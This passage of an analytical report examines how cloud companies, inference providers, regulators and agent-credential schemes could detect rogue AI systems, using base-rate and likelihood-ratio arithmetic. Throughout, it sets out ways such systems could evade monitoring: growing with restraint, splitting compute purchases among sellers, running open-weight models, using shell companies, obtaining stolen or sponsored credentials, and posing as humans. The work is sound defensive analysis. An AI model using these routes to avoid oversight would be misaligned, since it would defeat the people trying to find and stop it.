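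This objection is strong because each part of the scenario has a precedent. Agents have looked for paid work to cover their running costs, and one developed and published an app with almost no help. North Korean workers with false identities kept jobs at hundreds of companies, presumably because many of the workers did what they were hired to do. A software engineer told Bollinger and colleagues that looking for technical differences between agents and people would be "futile", and advised security teams to monitor agents as they would people. That advice makes sense for harmful acts, but such monitoring would find nothing suspicious about a person who does honest work and pays for a server.

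The main reply is that such restraint limits how fast the system can grow and how large it can get. Suppose it earns $100 a day, spends $75 on running costs and saves $25. If each new copy needs a reserve of 30 days' running costs while it looks for customers, the system needs 90 days to save the $2,250. If every copy does equally well, there will be about 17 after a year. A system that doubled every 10 days would have more than 1,000 copies after 100 days. The restrained system would probably grow more slowly than in this example, because its copies would compete for the same customers and drive down the price of their work. They also couldn't use the compute devoted to transcription for anything else.

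A detector might therefore be valuable even if it never catches a restrained system, because it makes faster growth risky. The company would have trouble confirming this benefit, though, because an absence of alerts could mean either that none of its customers are rogue systems or that some are and they all behave like ordinary businesses.

The strength of the reply depends on what makes a rogue AI dangerous. If the danger comes from having thousands of copies, slow growth gives people years to notice the system in some other way. If a single copy could do serious damage, for example by breaking into a power company's network, limiting its growth helps much less. Restraint may also come to slow growth less. If running costs dropped to a tenth and income stayed the same, the system in the example would save $92.50 a day and need only $225 for each copy, which it could save in less than three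 days. Its growth would then be limited mainly by how many customers it could find.

A system could also save money for a long time and then change its behaviour abruptly. After a sudden shift of 3 standard deviations, the sequential test would take about three days to reach even odds, or longer if years of normal behaviour had pushed the running ratio far below its starting value. The system might spend its savings in an afternoon, so an automatic spending cap would slow it down more reliably than an alert.

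Some agents may go unnoticed without restraint or deception, because the people in charge of them stop paying attention. Bollinger and colleagues' interviewees expected people to review an agent's work less carefully as it proves useful, and to lose track of what it has done. One predicted situations in which "AI just did things" and people let it because they had become lazy. Such an agent still has a principal, but the principal might not notice if it stopped obeying. To check whether the principal was still in control, somebody would have to ask them to stop the agent and see whether it stopped.

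## Large compute purchases and model providers as places to look

A company can choose which accounts to examine first, rather than treating all 100 million alike as the standard example does. One obvious criterion is how much a customer buys, because few customers buy a lot. Suppose 10 million customers rent a single processor each, 2,000 rent more than 1,000 each, and each group includes one rogue AI. The base rate is one in 10 million among the small customers and one in 2,000 among the large ones, so after the same alert, the odds that a customer is rogue are about 5,000 times higher for a large customer than for a small one.

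| | Customers with one processor | Customers with over 1,000 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Customers | 10 million | 2,000 |
| Chance that a flagged customer is rogue, at a likelihood ratio of 100 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 21 |
| Likelihood ratio needed for a precision of 10% | about 1.1 million | about 220 |
| Cost of reviewing every customer at $500 each | $5 billion | $1 million |

The company hardly needs a detector for the large customers. At 180 reviews a year each, eleven investigators could examine all 2,000.

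The example assumes that one of the large customers is rogue, which may well be false. Air and colleagues give prices of $2.50 to $4 an hour for a high-end processor, so 1,000 of them cost between $60,000 and $96,000 a day. That is roughly a thousand times the $75 that Bollinger and colleagues estimate for a highly active agent, and few rogue systems could afford it. If the chance that the group contains a rogue AI is only 1%, the average base rate falls to one in 200,000, and the advantage over the small customers shrinks from 5,000-fold to 50-fold. Reviewing all 2,000 customers would then be worth its cost only if stopping a system of that size were worth more than $100 million. Stopping it might be worth that much, because it could run many copies of itself or train a new model.

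Published counts of cloud customers by size are scarce. Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) estimate in *Governing Through the Cloud* that a training run of 10^26 operations, then the US reporting threshold, takes around 60,000 of Nvidia's H100 processors for 90 days. At the prices above, renting them would cost between $320 million and $520 million. They note that any one cloud company will have few such customers. It is less clear how many customers rent 100 or 1,000 processors, and these sizes matter more for a rogue AI.

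### Checking who the large customers are

Governments could require cloud companies to find out who their largest customers are, as banks must do with their own customers. Egan and Heim proposed such a rule for the United States in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023). The rule would apply above a threshold of total computing operations, which a cloud company can work out from the processor hours it already bills. Egan and Heim suggested an initial threshold of about the amount used to train GPT-4, which only a handful of models had reached at the time.

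Above the threshold, the cloud company would verify the customer's registration, directors and beneficial owners (the people who ultimately own or control it). It would ask what the compute was for, watch for use that didn't match the answer, and report high-risk customers to the government. An unclear source of funding is one suggested risk factor. A rogue AI would have trouble answering many of these questions. In a footnote, the paper considers an AI model that behaves like a computer worm and seeks more compute, and recommends making sure that anyone who obtains compute is a legitimate legal entity.

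A legal entity doesn't necessarily have a person in charge, though. Banks have long struggled with shell companies, which exist on paper and hide whoever controls them. A rogue AI with a willing or careless human helper could presumably use one.

The scheme also deals mainly with training new models and leaves aside the compute needed to run existing ones. A rogue AI that only ran copies of itself would stay far below the threshold.

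Heim and colleagues propose a broader role for cloud companies, which would keep records, verify what customers tell them and cut off those who break the rules. They point out that customers can falsify names, addresses and device details, but can hardly falsify how many processors they rent or for how long, because the company measures both for billing. The size of a purchase is therefore one of the most reliable facts a cloud company has about a customer.

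### The rules in late 2026

Governments have adopted only parts of these proposals. From October 2023, a US executive order required developers to report training runs above 10^26 operations, but the government rescinded it in January 2025. According to Baker Botts (2024), a US rule proposed in January 2024 would make cloud companies and their foreign resellers verify the identity of foreign customers and report foreigners who train large AI models that could help with cyberattacks. The rule was still not final in March 2025, according to AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*.

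The most important recent change is a US export rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. It is meant to stop companies in China and other restricted countries from renting advanced American chips in data centres abroad. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains that a supplier needs a licence if it knows a data centre will provide such a company with more than 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure of the chips' maximum speed. This is about 750 H100 or H200 processors, according to a TechCrunch estimate cited in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). The limit applies to the combined total across linked data centres, so dividing a purchase among them does not avoid it.

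According to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026), the rule also requires suppliers to find out whether a foreign data centre's customers come from restricted countries, and a refusal to answer counts as a warning sign. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) adds that operators may have to learn about their customers' customers, because the rule covers compute that reaches restricted companies through intermediaries.

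A rogue AI posing as a small French company could still pass, because the rule depends on where a customer has its headquarters, not on whether anyone controls the software it runs. The rule may help indirectly by giving data centres more information about who owns their large customers, which investigators could use later. The details may change, because the government is accepting comments until 18 January 2027, according to Legal 500's *Commerce Targets Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026).

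Some other rules cover whole data centres. Heim and colleagues mention an EU directive under which data centres with at least 500 kilowatts of computing equipment report their energy use and data traffic. Malaysia's trade minister said in November 2026 that data centres there would have to disclose their imports of graphics processors and their power use. These totals could reveal an undeclared data centre, but not a rogue customer inside a declared data centre.

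A rule also doesn't ensure that companies follow it. Egan and Heim recount that US regulators failed to enforce banks' reporting duties from 1972 to 1985, and few banks complied. Reporting rose sharply only after the Bank of Boston received a $500,000 penalty.

### What a provider can infer about a workload

A cloud company can learn something about what its customers' processors are doing without reading any code or data, because training a model and running one (inference) produce different patterns of power use, memory use and network traffic. Sorting activity by these patterns is called workload classification.

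Heim and colleagues cite classifiers that told AI workloads of ten model types apart with 95% accuracy. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) describes a classifier that used nine standard measurements, including power draw and temperature, taken once a second on nine models of Nvidia processor. It separated training from all other work with 98.2% accuracy, catching 98.9% of training and wrongly flagging 3.06% of other activity, a likelihood ratio of about 32. The detection rate fell to between 43% and 87% for the hardest kinds of disguised training, which the classifier had not seen before.

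An observer with the right equipment can get similar results from outside the machine. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, measured the power draw of a single H200 processor and used it to distinguish training, inference and non-AI work. Their classifier was 97% accurate on models that were new to it.

Heim and colleagues warn that even a 5% error rate may be too high if each mistake leads to a report to a regulator. Researchers also ran most of the test workloads themselves, so real customers' activity is probably more varied.

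A bigger problem for finding a rogue AI is that these classifiers detect training, which plenty of legitimate customers also do. The ratio of 32 applies only to distinguishing training from other work. Suppose a rogue AI rents 1,000 processors to train a successor, and one in five legitimate customers of that size also trains models. With Rahman and Tajdari's error rates, the classifier flags 98.9% of such rogue systems and about 22% of the legitimate customers. As evidence that a customer is rogue, a flag therefore has a likelihood ratio of only about 4.4, and even a perfect training classifier would have a ratio of 5.

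If a rogue AI only runs copies of itself, the classifier labels its workload as inference. If half of legitimate customers also run models, that label is about twice as likely for the rogue AI as for a legitimate customer.

Workload classification is more useful for checking a customer's account of its work. Heim and colleagues suggest that large customers declare what they intend to do, that software check this against the processors' activity, and that staff follow up when the result is unclear. A customer that claims to render films while training a language model would deserve a closer look. But a rogue AI that earns money by running a model for customers could declare this truthfully and pass the check.

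### The claim about traffic to model providers

Bollinger and colleagues instead recommend traffic to inference providers as the main open-source signal for near-term monitoring. They adopt the view of a cybersecurity director they interviewed, who called monitoring this traffic "the single most reliable detection strategy available today".

The most capable models need at least eight to sixteen graphics processors, and the interviewee put the figure at 72 or more for "mixture of experts" models, which consist of many specialised parts. Few organisations can supply this at scale, so an agent that depends on such a model must send each step of its reasoning to one of a small number of companies, however well it disguises the rest of its activity. Models also increasingly gain ability by reasoning for longer, which requires an agent to use more of a provider's output. Bollinger and colleagues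 cite industry projections that running models would take about two thirds of all AI compute in 2026, up from one third in 2023.

This shows that a rogue agent of this kind cannot avoid contacting an inference provider, which means a high detection rate. It doesn't show that such traffic is rare among legitimate agents. If every rogue agent contacts a provider and 80% of legitimate agents do too, the likelihood ratio is 1.25, so the traffic is only weak evidence that an agent is rogue. Bollinger and colleagues acknowledge that volume alone is no longer a reliable signal. The claim also rests on one practitioner's judgement, and nobody has measured a detection rate or a false-positive rate for this signal.

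Access is also difficult, because a server's connections can normally be seen only from the server itself or by its hosting company and the network operators that carry the traffic. The paper's summary states that outsiders can monitor this traffic without privileged access or legal powers, but the paper also describes the method as close to signals intelligence, the interception of communications, which is mostly a job for governments. If an agent gets model access through a reseller, even a network operator may see only the reseller.

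### What the provider knows that an outsider does not

The inference provider is much better placed than an outside observer because it can connect an account's records over months. Unless the customer has turned off text logging, the provider may see what instructions an agent received and how long ago a person last wrote to it. A long silence from people is weak evidence on its own, but the provider can combine it with other signs.

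The text may also look harmless. "Rent four servers and install the transcription software" is an ordinary request whether or not anyone is in charge of the agent. A monitor like *StepShield*'s LLMJudge, with a likelihood ratio of about 17, would be far too weak to search every account's text for rogue agents.

Provider logs become far more useful when someone else supplies a lead. Suppose a victim traces an attack to a server, and the server's traffic points to 20 accounts at an inference provider, one of which must belong to the attacker. Each account then has a 1 in 20 chance of being the attacker's, and a flag from a monitor with a likelihood ratio of 17 would raise that chance to about 47%. Because there are few providers, investigators have to ask only a few companies for records. After the attack on Hugging Face, a comparison of two companies' records identified the agents responsible.

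The provider can then close the account, which would immediately stop an agent that depends on that one model, even if the agent still has money and servers. The concentration that Bollinger and colleagues describe is therefore more useful for stopping a known rogue agent than for finding an unknown one.

### Models that need no provider

An agent that runs an open-weight model itself has no provider to log its text, refuse its requests or close its account. Developers also alter such models to make them refuse less. Bollinger and colleagues cite an analysis of 8,608 modified models on Hugging Face, which people had downloaded 43.1 million times. The modified versions complied with 80% of unsafe requests, compared with 19.2% for the originals.

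How much open-weight models weaken monitoring at providers depends on how far they trail the best closed models, and the gap differs between tasks. On the narrow task of breaking into weakly defended servers and installing a copy, the small open-weight model Qwen3.6-27B did as well as GPT-5.4. A rogue AI that needed only this skill could already do without a provider. For harder tasks, an agent may still need a closed model, but monitoring at providers covers those tasks only until open-weight models catch up.

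Running a large open-weight model still takes hardware. An agent that rented eight to sixteen processors for it would no longer appear in an inference provider's records, but would appear in those of a cloud company, where it would be an unremarkable customer. If the agent ran the model on hardware that it or a helper already controlled, it would appear in neither company's records.

### Purchases split among sellers

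A large buyer can also avoid attention by splitting its purchases into smaller ones. When US law made banks report cash transactions of more than $10,000 in a day, some customers began dividing their payments to stay below the limit, a practice banks call structuring. Egan and Heim expect compute buyers to do the same, and they suggest that cloud companies share information to find customers who buy from several of them. They note that US competition law may restrict such sharing.

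Splitting a purchase among cloud companies hampers some uses of compute more than others. The processors that train a large model must exchange data constantly over fast connections, so dividing the work among distant companies would slow it down. A developer could instead train for a while at one company and continue at another. Each partial run can stay below the limit on total compute while using compute at the rate of a frontier training run, so Heim and colleagues want cloud companies to estimate the rate as well as the total.

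Copies of a finished model, by contrast, can work independently, so a rogue AI that wanted 1,000 processors to run them could rent 20 from each of 50 companies with little loss. In the example at the start of this section, it would then appear as 50 of the millions of smaller customers rather than as one of the 2,000 large ones.

Identity checks on smaller purchases would make it riskier to split a large purchase into small ones. If each check had an independent 10% chance of exposing a false customer, there would be a 99.5% chance that at least one of 50 purchases would be exposed, and investigators could then look for the linked accounts. If companies checked only customers with more than 1,000 processors, none of the 50 purchases would be checked. But at $5 per customer, checking all 10 million single-processor customers would cost $50 million. The checks would also miss any helper who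 used their real identity.

### How large an acquisition would have to be

The prices and thresholds above give a rough idea of what monitoring by size could reveal. The costs in this table are based on an assumed price of $2.50 to $4 an hour for each processor.

| Acquisition | Cost per day | How it would appear |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Model output for one highly active agent | $75 or more | An ordinary account at an inference provider |
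| 8 to 16 processors | $480 to $1,500 | An ordinary small cloud customer |
| 72 processors | $4,300 to $6,900 | A medium-sized customer, probably with a sales contact |
| 750 processors | $45,000 to $72,000 | A large customer whose ownership a data centre may have to check |
| 60,000 processors | $3.6 million to $5.8 million | One of a cloud company's few largest customers |

A rogue AI that tried to train a frontier model would have to buy compute from one of a few sellers. The seller would know the customer's name, ask about its finances and probably negotiate a contract. These checks might expose a false identity. A cloud company could also plausibly review every customer that buys around 750 processors, which would include the AI if it bought them all in one place. Somewhere below 100 processors, there are too many customers to check individually, and a detector would again need a higher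 likelihood ratio than any existing detector achieves.

Systems below that size can still do a great deal. Just under 750 processors are enough for 46 to 93 servers, each running a highly capable model. If one server produces 1,000 tokens a second (an invented figure), it can support about 17 agents as active as the one Bollinger and colleagues describe, so the whole system could run roughly 800 to 1,600 agents. About 700 agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face. A system with a single server could run a small business, send fraudulent emails or look for machines to break into.

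Looking for large purchases also means detecting growth late. If a system starts with eight processors and doubles its compute every 10 days, it takes about 65 days to reach 750, even if it buys everything from one company. In that time it could earn money, open accounts elsewhere and find people willing to help it.

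## Identifying legitimate agents instead of searching for rogue ones

A cloud company could ask legitimate agents to prove who they act for and focus on the accounts that offer no proof, instead of searching millions of small customers for a rogue AI. This proof, called an agent credential, shows cryptographically which agent is acting, for whom and with what authority.

Anomaly detection needs a model of how legitimate agents normally behave, and that behaviour changes every month, whereas a credential check works the same way whether the agent is buying shoes or renting servers. In *How Agentic AI Will Reshape Payments*, a note for the International Monetary Fund, Davidovic and Tourpe (2026) argue that fraud models based on human behaviour stop working when agents make the payments. They consider it essential to verify both the agent's identity and the authority its user gave it.

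### One payment, step by step

Credentials rely on digital signatures. An agent signs a message with a secret key, and anyone with the matching public key can check that the signature is genuine and that nobody has altered the message.

Suppose the owner of the small transcription firm wants an agent to rent one more server for at most $200. The purchase might work as follows under Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), whose rules are set out in AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*:

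1. The bank verifies the owner's identity when they open an account, as it would for any customer. AP2 comes in after this check.
2. The agent drafts a permission, called an open mandate, that lists what it may buy, the budget and an expiry date. The draft also contains the agent's public key, so no other agent can use it. A screen that runs ordinary code, with no AI model involved, shows the draft to the owner, who signs it.
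3. The agent finds a server for $180, and the server company sends a signed offer. The agent uses its own key to sign a closed mandate, which covers only this offer.
4. The bank checks the signatures and the budget. If they are in order, it releases the payment details for this purchase.
5. The server company checks that the agent accepted the offer unchanged and that the purchase is within the owner's limits. Its payment processor checks that the payment details belong to this purchase. The agent and the bank then get signed receipts, which can serve as evidence in a dispute.
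6. If the owner changes their mind, somebody has to cancel the permission. AP2 describes no step for this and instead recommends that permissions expire as soon as the task allows. Other systems do allow cancellation. Biometric Update reports that the identity company Okta supports short-lived agent credentials that a security team can revoke at any time.

AP2 requires ordinary code, not an AI model, to carry out all these checks. Davidovic and Tourpe recommend the same separation. In their model, an AI system works out what the user wants and proposes a purchase, fixed rules decide whether the purchase may go ahead, and a conventional payment system moves the money. The seller therefore doesn't have to judge whether the agent's reasoning is sound.

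Signed limits would help with the agent that was told to find a shirt but bought it, because the sale would have failed without signed permission to buy. But an agent that knows its owner's card number could still use an ordinary checkout page. UCP's *AP2 Mandates*, part of a Google standard for shopping by agents, closes this loophole only where both the shopping platform and the seller support AP2. The seller must then refuse any purchase without a signed mandate.

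AP2 also forbids an agent from presenting a second open mandate unless the seller or bank rejected the previous one. This rule is meant to stop the agent from approving several purchases with one permission. A rogue AI could ignore it, so the bank would have to keep its own record of which permissions an agent had already used.

### What the current schemes prove

Four major standards for agent payments appeared within about a year, each covering a different layer of the payment, according to Clifford Chance's *Roundtable on agentic payments and the emerging regulatory landscape* (2026). Other schemes identify agents on any website, whether or not the agents buy anything.

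Web Bot Auth is one scheme for identifying automated agents, described by Meunier and Major (2026) in *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic*. An agent's operator publishes a public key at a web address. The agent signs each request with the matching private key and names that address, and the website fetches the public key to check the signature. A valid signature proves only that the sender holds the matching private key. Meunier and Major point out that it doesn't show who operates the agent, whether the agent is harmless or whether anyone authorised the request. The operator can also abandon one address and start again at another. A rogue AI with its own website could therefore produce valid signatures.

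Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol also uses signatures, but Visa first decides which agents get a key. VentureBeat's *Visa just launched a protocol to secure the AI shopping boom* reports that agents are vetted for trust and reliability. Visa's *Getting started with Trusted Agent Protocol* explains that a merchant checks the signature to confirm that a request comes from an approved agent. Further signatures can help the merchant recognise the customer and take payment. Vetting an agent doesn't show what a customer later told it to do, which is what AP2's mandates are for.

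Several companies sell different kinds of products under the label "know your agent". Those from LexisNexis Risk Solutions and BioCatch mainly detect agents and assess what they do. Socure, which sells identity checks, plans to go further with a credential that links an agent to a verified person or business. Any website will be able to check the credential without contacting Socure, according to Biometric Update's *Socure launches Agent Intelligence to verify who's behind AI agents* (2026).

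| Scheme | What a successful check proves | Use in late 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Web Bot Auth | The sender holds a key published at a certain web address | Several large companies use it, though the standard is still a draft |
| Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol | Visa has approved the agent | Early; Visa has run pilots of agent payments |
| AP2 | A user signed limits, and this purchase is within them | Early; an industry group is developing it further |
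| Socure's Agent Credential | A verified person or business stands behind the agent | Planned for the second quarter of 2027 |

Web Bot Auth, in which bots sign their requests, seems to be the most widely used method of identifying agents. *Verify an AI Agent*, a practitioner's guide reviewed in August 2026, reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Cloudflare use it in production. Cloudflare, which delivers and protects websites for other companies, served 22.7% of all websites in May 2026, according to figures cited in *On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot* (Fayolle, Laperdrix and colleagues, 2026). Its competitor Akamai also checks the signatures and lets each customer decide whether to allow, challenge, delay or block a signed request, as Akamai's *The new reality of automated traffic* explains. But NameOcean's *Beyond Headers and Handshakes*, a less reliable source, reports that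 Google signed only some of its bots' requests.

The payment schemes are at an earlier stage. PYMNTS's *Visa Credentials Soar as Payments Hyperscaler Eyes Agentic Commerce* reports that Visa's programme for agent payments had more than 100 partners by January 2026, over 30 of which were building in its test environment. By April, Visa was offering banks tests with live cards and real merchants. In July, it still described shopping by agents as at an early stage, according to the earnings call summary in StatementDog's *Visa Inc. (V) 2026 Q3 法說會逐字稿* (2026). Neither Visa nor Google appears to have published how many payments use its protocol. Agents already make x402 payments without having to identify a principal. But Davidovic and Tourpe note that AP2 has an extension for x402, so an agent could in principle make such payments under a signed mandate.

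Oscilar found that 15% of agent sessions carried no identifying header or signature. The other 85% didn't necessarily have credentials, because the figure counts headers and signatures together, and a header is text that any program can send.

### Tracing authority back to a person

Many apps already act for users through OAuth 2.0, the protocol behind the screens where you allow an app to read your calendar. *AI Identity* (2026) explains that OAuth suits agents poorly because it assumes that a person is present to give consent and that permission passes directly from one program to one service. Without changes to the protocol, a company has to let the agent reuse its user's login or give it a long-lasting key with broad powers. Both make it harder to hold anyone accountable for what the agent does.

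*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025) proposes extending OAuth and a related login protocol, OpenID Connect, so that users can formally delegate authority to agents. It also suggests letting users set a policy for all their agents in one place.

*OpenID Connect for Agents (OIDC-A) 1.0* (2025) requires that an agent delegating work to another agent pass on no more authority than it has, and that whoever receives a request check the whole chain of delegation. If the transcription firm's agent is allowed to spend $200 on servers and hires a purchasing agent, that second agent can't spend $300 or buy advertising. The proposal also recommends time limits and calls for a way to revoke permissions.

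Nobody can yet check such chains reliably. *AI Identity* found no production-ready standard that lets every service along a chain trace it back to the person who started it. AP2's current version doesn't cover delegation between agents, and Web Bot Auth doesn't define delegation at all. A rogue AI might exploit this gap by claiming to work for an honest customer's agent.

Official standards are also at an early stage. In February 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, which consists mostly of questions, such as whether an agent's identity should last for one task or permanently, whether it should be tied to particular hardware, and how to issue and revoke keys. NIST aims to adapt existing standards so that an agent's actions can be traced to the human authority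 that delegated them, according to Biometric Update's *NIST concept paper explores identity and authorization controls for AI agents*. It received more than 600 formal responses. The programme for Galluzzo's *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (2026) indicates that in November NIST was still planning a project to demonstrate the technology.

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards, is behind schedule on Web Bot Auth. The charter in IETF's *Web Bot Auth (webbotauth)* gives April 2026 as the date for submitting the main specifications for approval, but Meunier and Major's version of 1 September was still a draft. In April, Google donated AP2 to the FIDO Alliance, an industry group that develops login standards, according to PPC Land's *FIDO Alliance forms working groups to lock down AI agent payments* (2026).

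The law may take even longer to adapt. Davidovic and Tourpe note that most payment rules require each payment to be traceable to an instruction from the account holder, but a mandate can cover purchases the holder has never seen. They suggest that regulators consider "know-your-agent" rules, which would link each financial agent's identity to a legal entity.

### The effect on the standard example

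Suppose that 99% of the legitimate accounts in the standard example hold credentials linked to a principal, and that 20% of the rogue accounts have obtained such credentials too. These percentages are invented.

| | Rogue accounts | Legitimate accounts | Base rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| With a credential | 20 | about 99 million | about 1 in 5 million |
| Without a credential | 80 | about 1 million | 8 in 100,000 |

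Rogue systems hold one in a million accounts overall, 80 in a million accounts without credentials, and about one in five million accounts with credentials.

A detector needs a likelihood ratio of about 1,400, instead of 111,000, to reach 10% precision among the accounts without credentials. The strictest payment-system detector in *Project Hertha* had a ratio of about 1,900. If its error rates were the same for these accounts, it would flag 15 of the 80 rogue accounts and about 100 legitimate ones, which is a precision of 13% instead of about 0.19%.

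The missing credential alone would justify some responses. Under the costs assumed earlier, a $500 review is worthwhile at odds better than 1 to 20,000, and these accounts have odds of 1 to 12,500. But reviewing all of them would take 100 investigators about 55 years. Asking each account for proof would be quicker and would cost about $5 million, at $5 per account.

This calculation probably overstates the detector's precision, because the million legitimate accounts without credentials are not a random sample. Many would belong to hobbyists, people who value privacy and developers with home-made software, who are also more likely to pay with a prepaid card or keep odd hours. If these million accounts triggered the detector ten times as often as other legitimate accounts, it would flag 1,000 of them instead of 100, and its precision would fall to about 1.5%.

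The benefit also depends on nearly everyone taking part. In this table, 20% of rogue accounts always have credentials.

| Legitimate accounts with credentials | Legitimate accounts without | Rogue accounts per million without credentials | Likelihood ratio needed for 10% precision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 90 million | 0.9 | about 125,000 |
| 50% | 50 million | 1.6 | about 69,000 |
| 90% | 10 million | 8 | about 14,000 |
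| 99% | 1 million | 80 | about 1,400 |
| 99.9% | 100,000 | 800 | about 140 |

The scheme helps very little at 50% adoption. At 10%, it is slightly counterproductive, because rogue accounts are then more likely than legitimate ones to have a credential. The scheme may therefore look like a failure early on, even if it would eventually work well.

Rogue systems could also avoid the scrutiny by posing as people, who need no agent credential. Suppose the company has another 900 million accounts that only people use. If the 80 rogue systems without credentials pass for human customers, the base rate in that group is about 1 in 11 million. A credential scheme therefore still needs a detector that recognises agents. Fayolle and colleagues could distinguish all six web agents they tested from human visitors using technical traces of the connection and browser. But their human visits came from just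 two computers, so real customers would probably be harder to separate from agents.

### Rogue systems with valid credentials

The 20 rogue accounts with credentials would be harder to find than before. A detector would need a likelihood ratio of about 550,000 to reach 10% precision among accounts with credentials. If sellers also stopped examining those accounts, a credential would protect a rogue AI from detection.

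A credential shows that somebody granted an agent authority, but not that the agent behaves well or still obeys that person. Socure similarly objects that credential schemes can verify a claim about an agent but not whether the person making it is trustworthy. The company sells a trust score that is supposed to fill this gap, but a score based on the principal's history would not reveal that a reliable principal had lost control of an agent.

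If a person had to renew every agent's credential monthly, an agent that outlived its owner would lose its credential within a month. At one minute per renewal, the owners of 99 million agent accounts would spend about 20 million hours a year renewing credentials, and many would approve renewals without checking or let software do it. A stricter rule could require owners to pause the agent at each renewal to show that they can still stop it. Pausing would be inconvenient for businesses that depend on their agents, so the rule might make sense only for agents with large budgets.

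AI systems can steal credentials, as the attack on Hugging Face showed. If thieves, human or AI, stole one in 10,000 of the 99 million credentials in a year, they would have about 9,900, far more than 100 rogue systems would need. AP2 makes theft harder because a mandate is useless without the agent's secret key. A thief who copied both could still spend only what the mandate allowed. A $200 mandate would pay for less than three days of model output for a highly active agent, which Bollinger and colleagues estimate costs $75 a day.

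Revocation limits the damage once somebody notices a theft, but an intruder who gained control of the revocation system could shut out thousands of legitimate agents at once. Davidovic and Tourpe discuss the same danger for emergency switches that stop agents' payments. They recommend dividing control among several parts of the payment system and using gradual restrictions instead of sudden shutdowns.

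A willing sponsor is a harder problem. Someone could vouch for a rogue AI, much as Christina Chapman covered for North Korean workers, and the credential would be genuine and pass every check. The AI would not be rogue if the sponsor could still stop it and took responsibility for it. If the sponsor couldn't stop it, the credential would at least give investigators a name, and the threat of liability might discourage people from sponsoring systems they don't control.

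Issuers could also limit how many agents one person may sponsor. With a limit of 20, a system of 1,600 agents would need 80 sponsors, and each additional sponsor would make exposure more likely. But businesses need a higher limit, so a sponsor might set up a shell company to get one.

### Privacy, anonymity and access

A credential that names the principal could let companies track everything a person does through agents. Sellers would learn more about their customers than they do now, and an issuer involved in every check could record them all. Revealing less would partly address this. AP2 requires an agent to show a seller or bank only the limits relevant to the purchase, and a website will be able to check Socure's credential without contacting Socure. *Anonymous Bot Authentication* (Rescorla and Barnes, 2026) proposes a system that would let websites separate wanted from unwanted traffic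 without tying a request to a particular sender. This would protect privacy well, but it would also make it harder to link a rogue AI's accounts or trace them to a sponsor. A bank may need to know the principal's name even if a news site does not.

Some people need to use agents anonymously, for example a journalist researching a criminal group or someone hiding from a violent partner. An issuer could verify the person's name and keep it from sellers unless a court orders its release, but this would not satisfy someone who distrusts the issuer or the courts. Sellers could also accept anonymous agents for small purchases. With a cap of $10 a day per account, an agent that needed $75 a day would have to open eight accounts, and a system of 1,600 such agents sharing accounts would need 12,000. The cap would restrict a large rogue system much more than a journalist, although a small system could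 probably operate within it.

Open-source developers worry that independent software would be shut out if only agents from approved companies could buy things. Anyone can download OpenClaw and run it at home, for example, and no company vouches for the copies. Credentials could still cover these agents, because a seller mainly needs to know who is responsible for an agent, not who wrote it. A bank could issue a credential to a customer who runs their own copy of OpenClaw, and Web Bot Auth already lets anyone with a web address publish a key without asking for approval. Visa's vetting is harder to reconcile with independent software, because a user can change the program after Visa has approved it.

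The objection about gatekeeping is the hardest to answer, because a few large companies are helping to write the rules and could benefit from them. According to the FIDO Alliance, members from CVS Health, Google and OpenAI chaired its group on agent authentication at launch, and members from Mastercard and Visa chaired the one on payments. *Towards an Agent-First Web* (2026) reports that Cloudflare, which routes over 16% of internet traffic, began blocking AI crawlers (programs that collect web pages for AI companies) by default in July 2025. On the same day, according to Crawlbase's *Web Bot Auth signed agents* (2026), Cloudflare added Web Bot Auth to its programme for verified bots and opened a trial in which crawlers pay for access. Crawlbase sells tools for collecting web data, so it has an interest in criticising such controls, but the concern is reasonable because a company that decides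 which agents count as verified can also favour its partners or charge its competitors.

Supporters can reply that the standards are open and that no single company has to issue every credential. The IETF's charter commits the group to addressing effects on the openness of the web and to avoiding bottlenecks, and Socure says its trust score will accept credentials from any issuer. But an open standard doesn't oblige anyone to admit an agent. Regulators could require banks and large platforms to treat credentials from all qualified issuers equally, but still let them refuse agents that behave badly.

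Having many issuers weakens security because rogue systems would look for the least careful one. Suppose one issuer vouches for 1% of the legitimate accounts that hold credentials and, through poor checks, for 60 of the 100 rogue accounts. About 6 in 100,000 of its accounts would be rogue, 60 times the average for all accounts. Sellers that recorded the issuer of each credential could examine this issuer's accounts more closely without excluding other issuers' customers. But they would need confirmed rogue accounts to identify the careless issuer.
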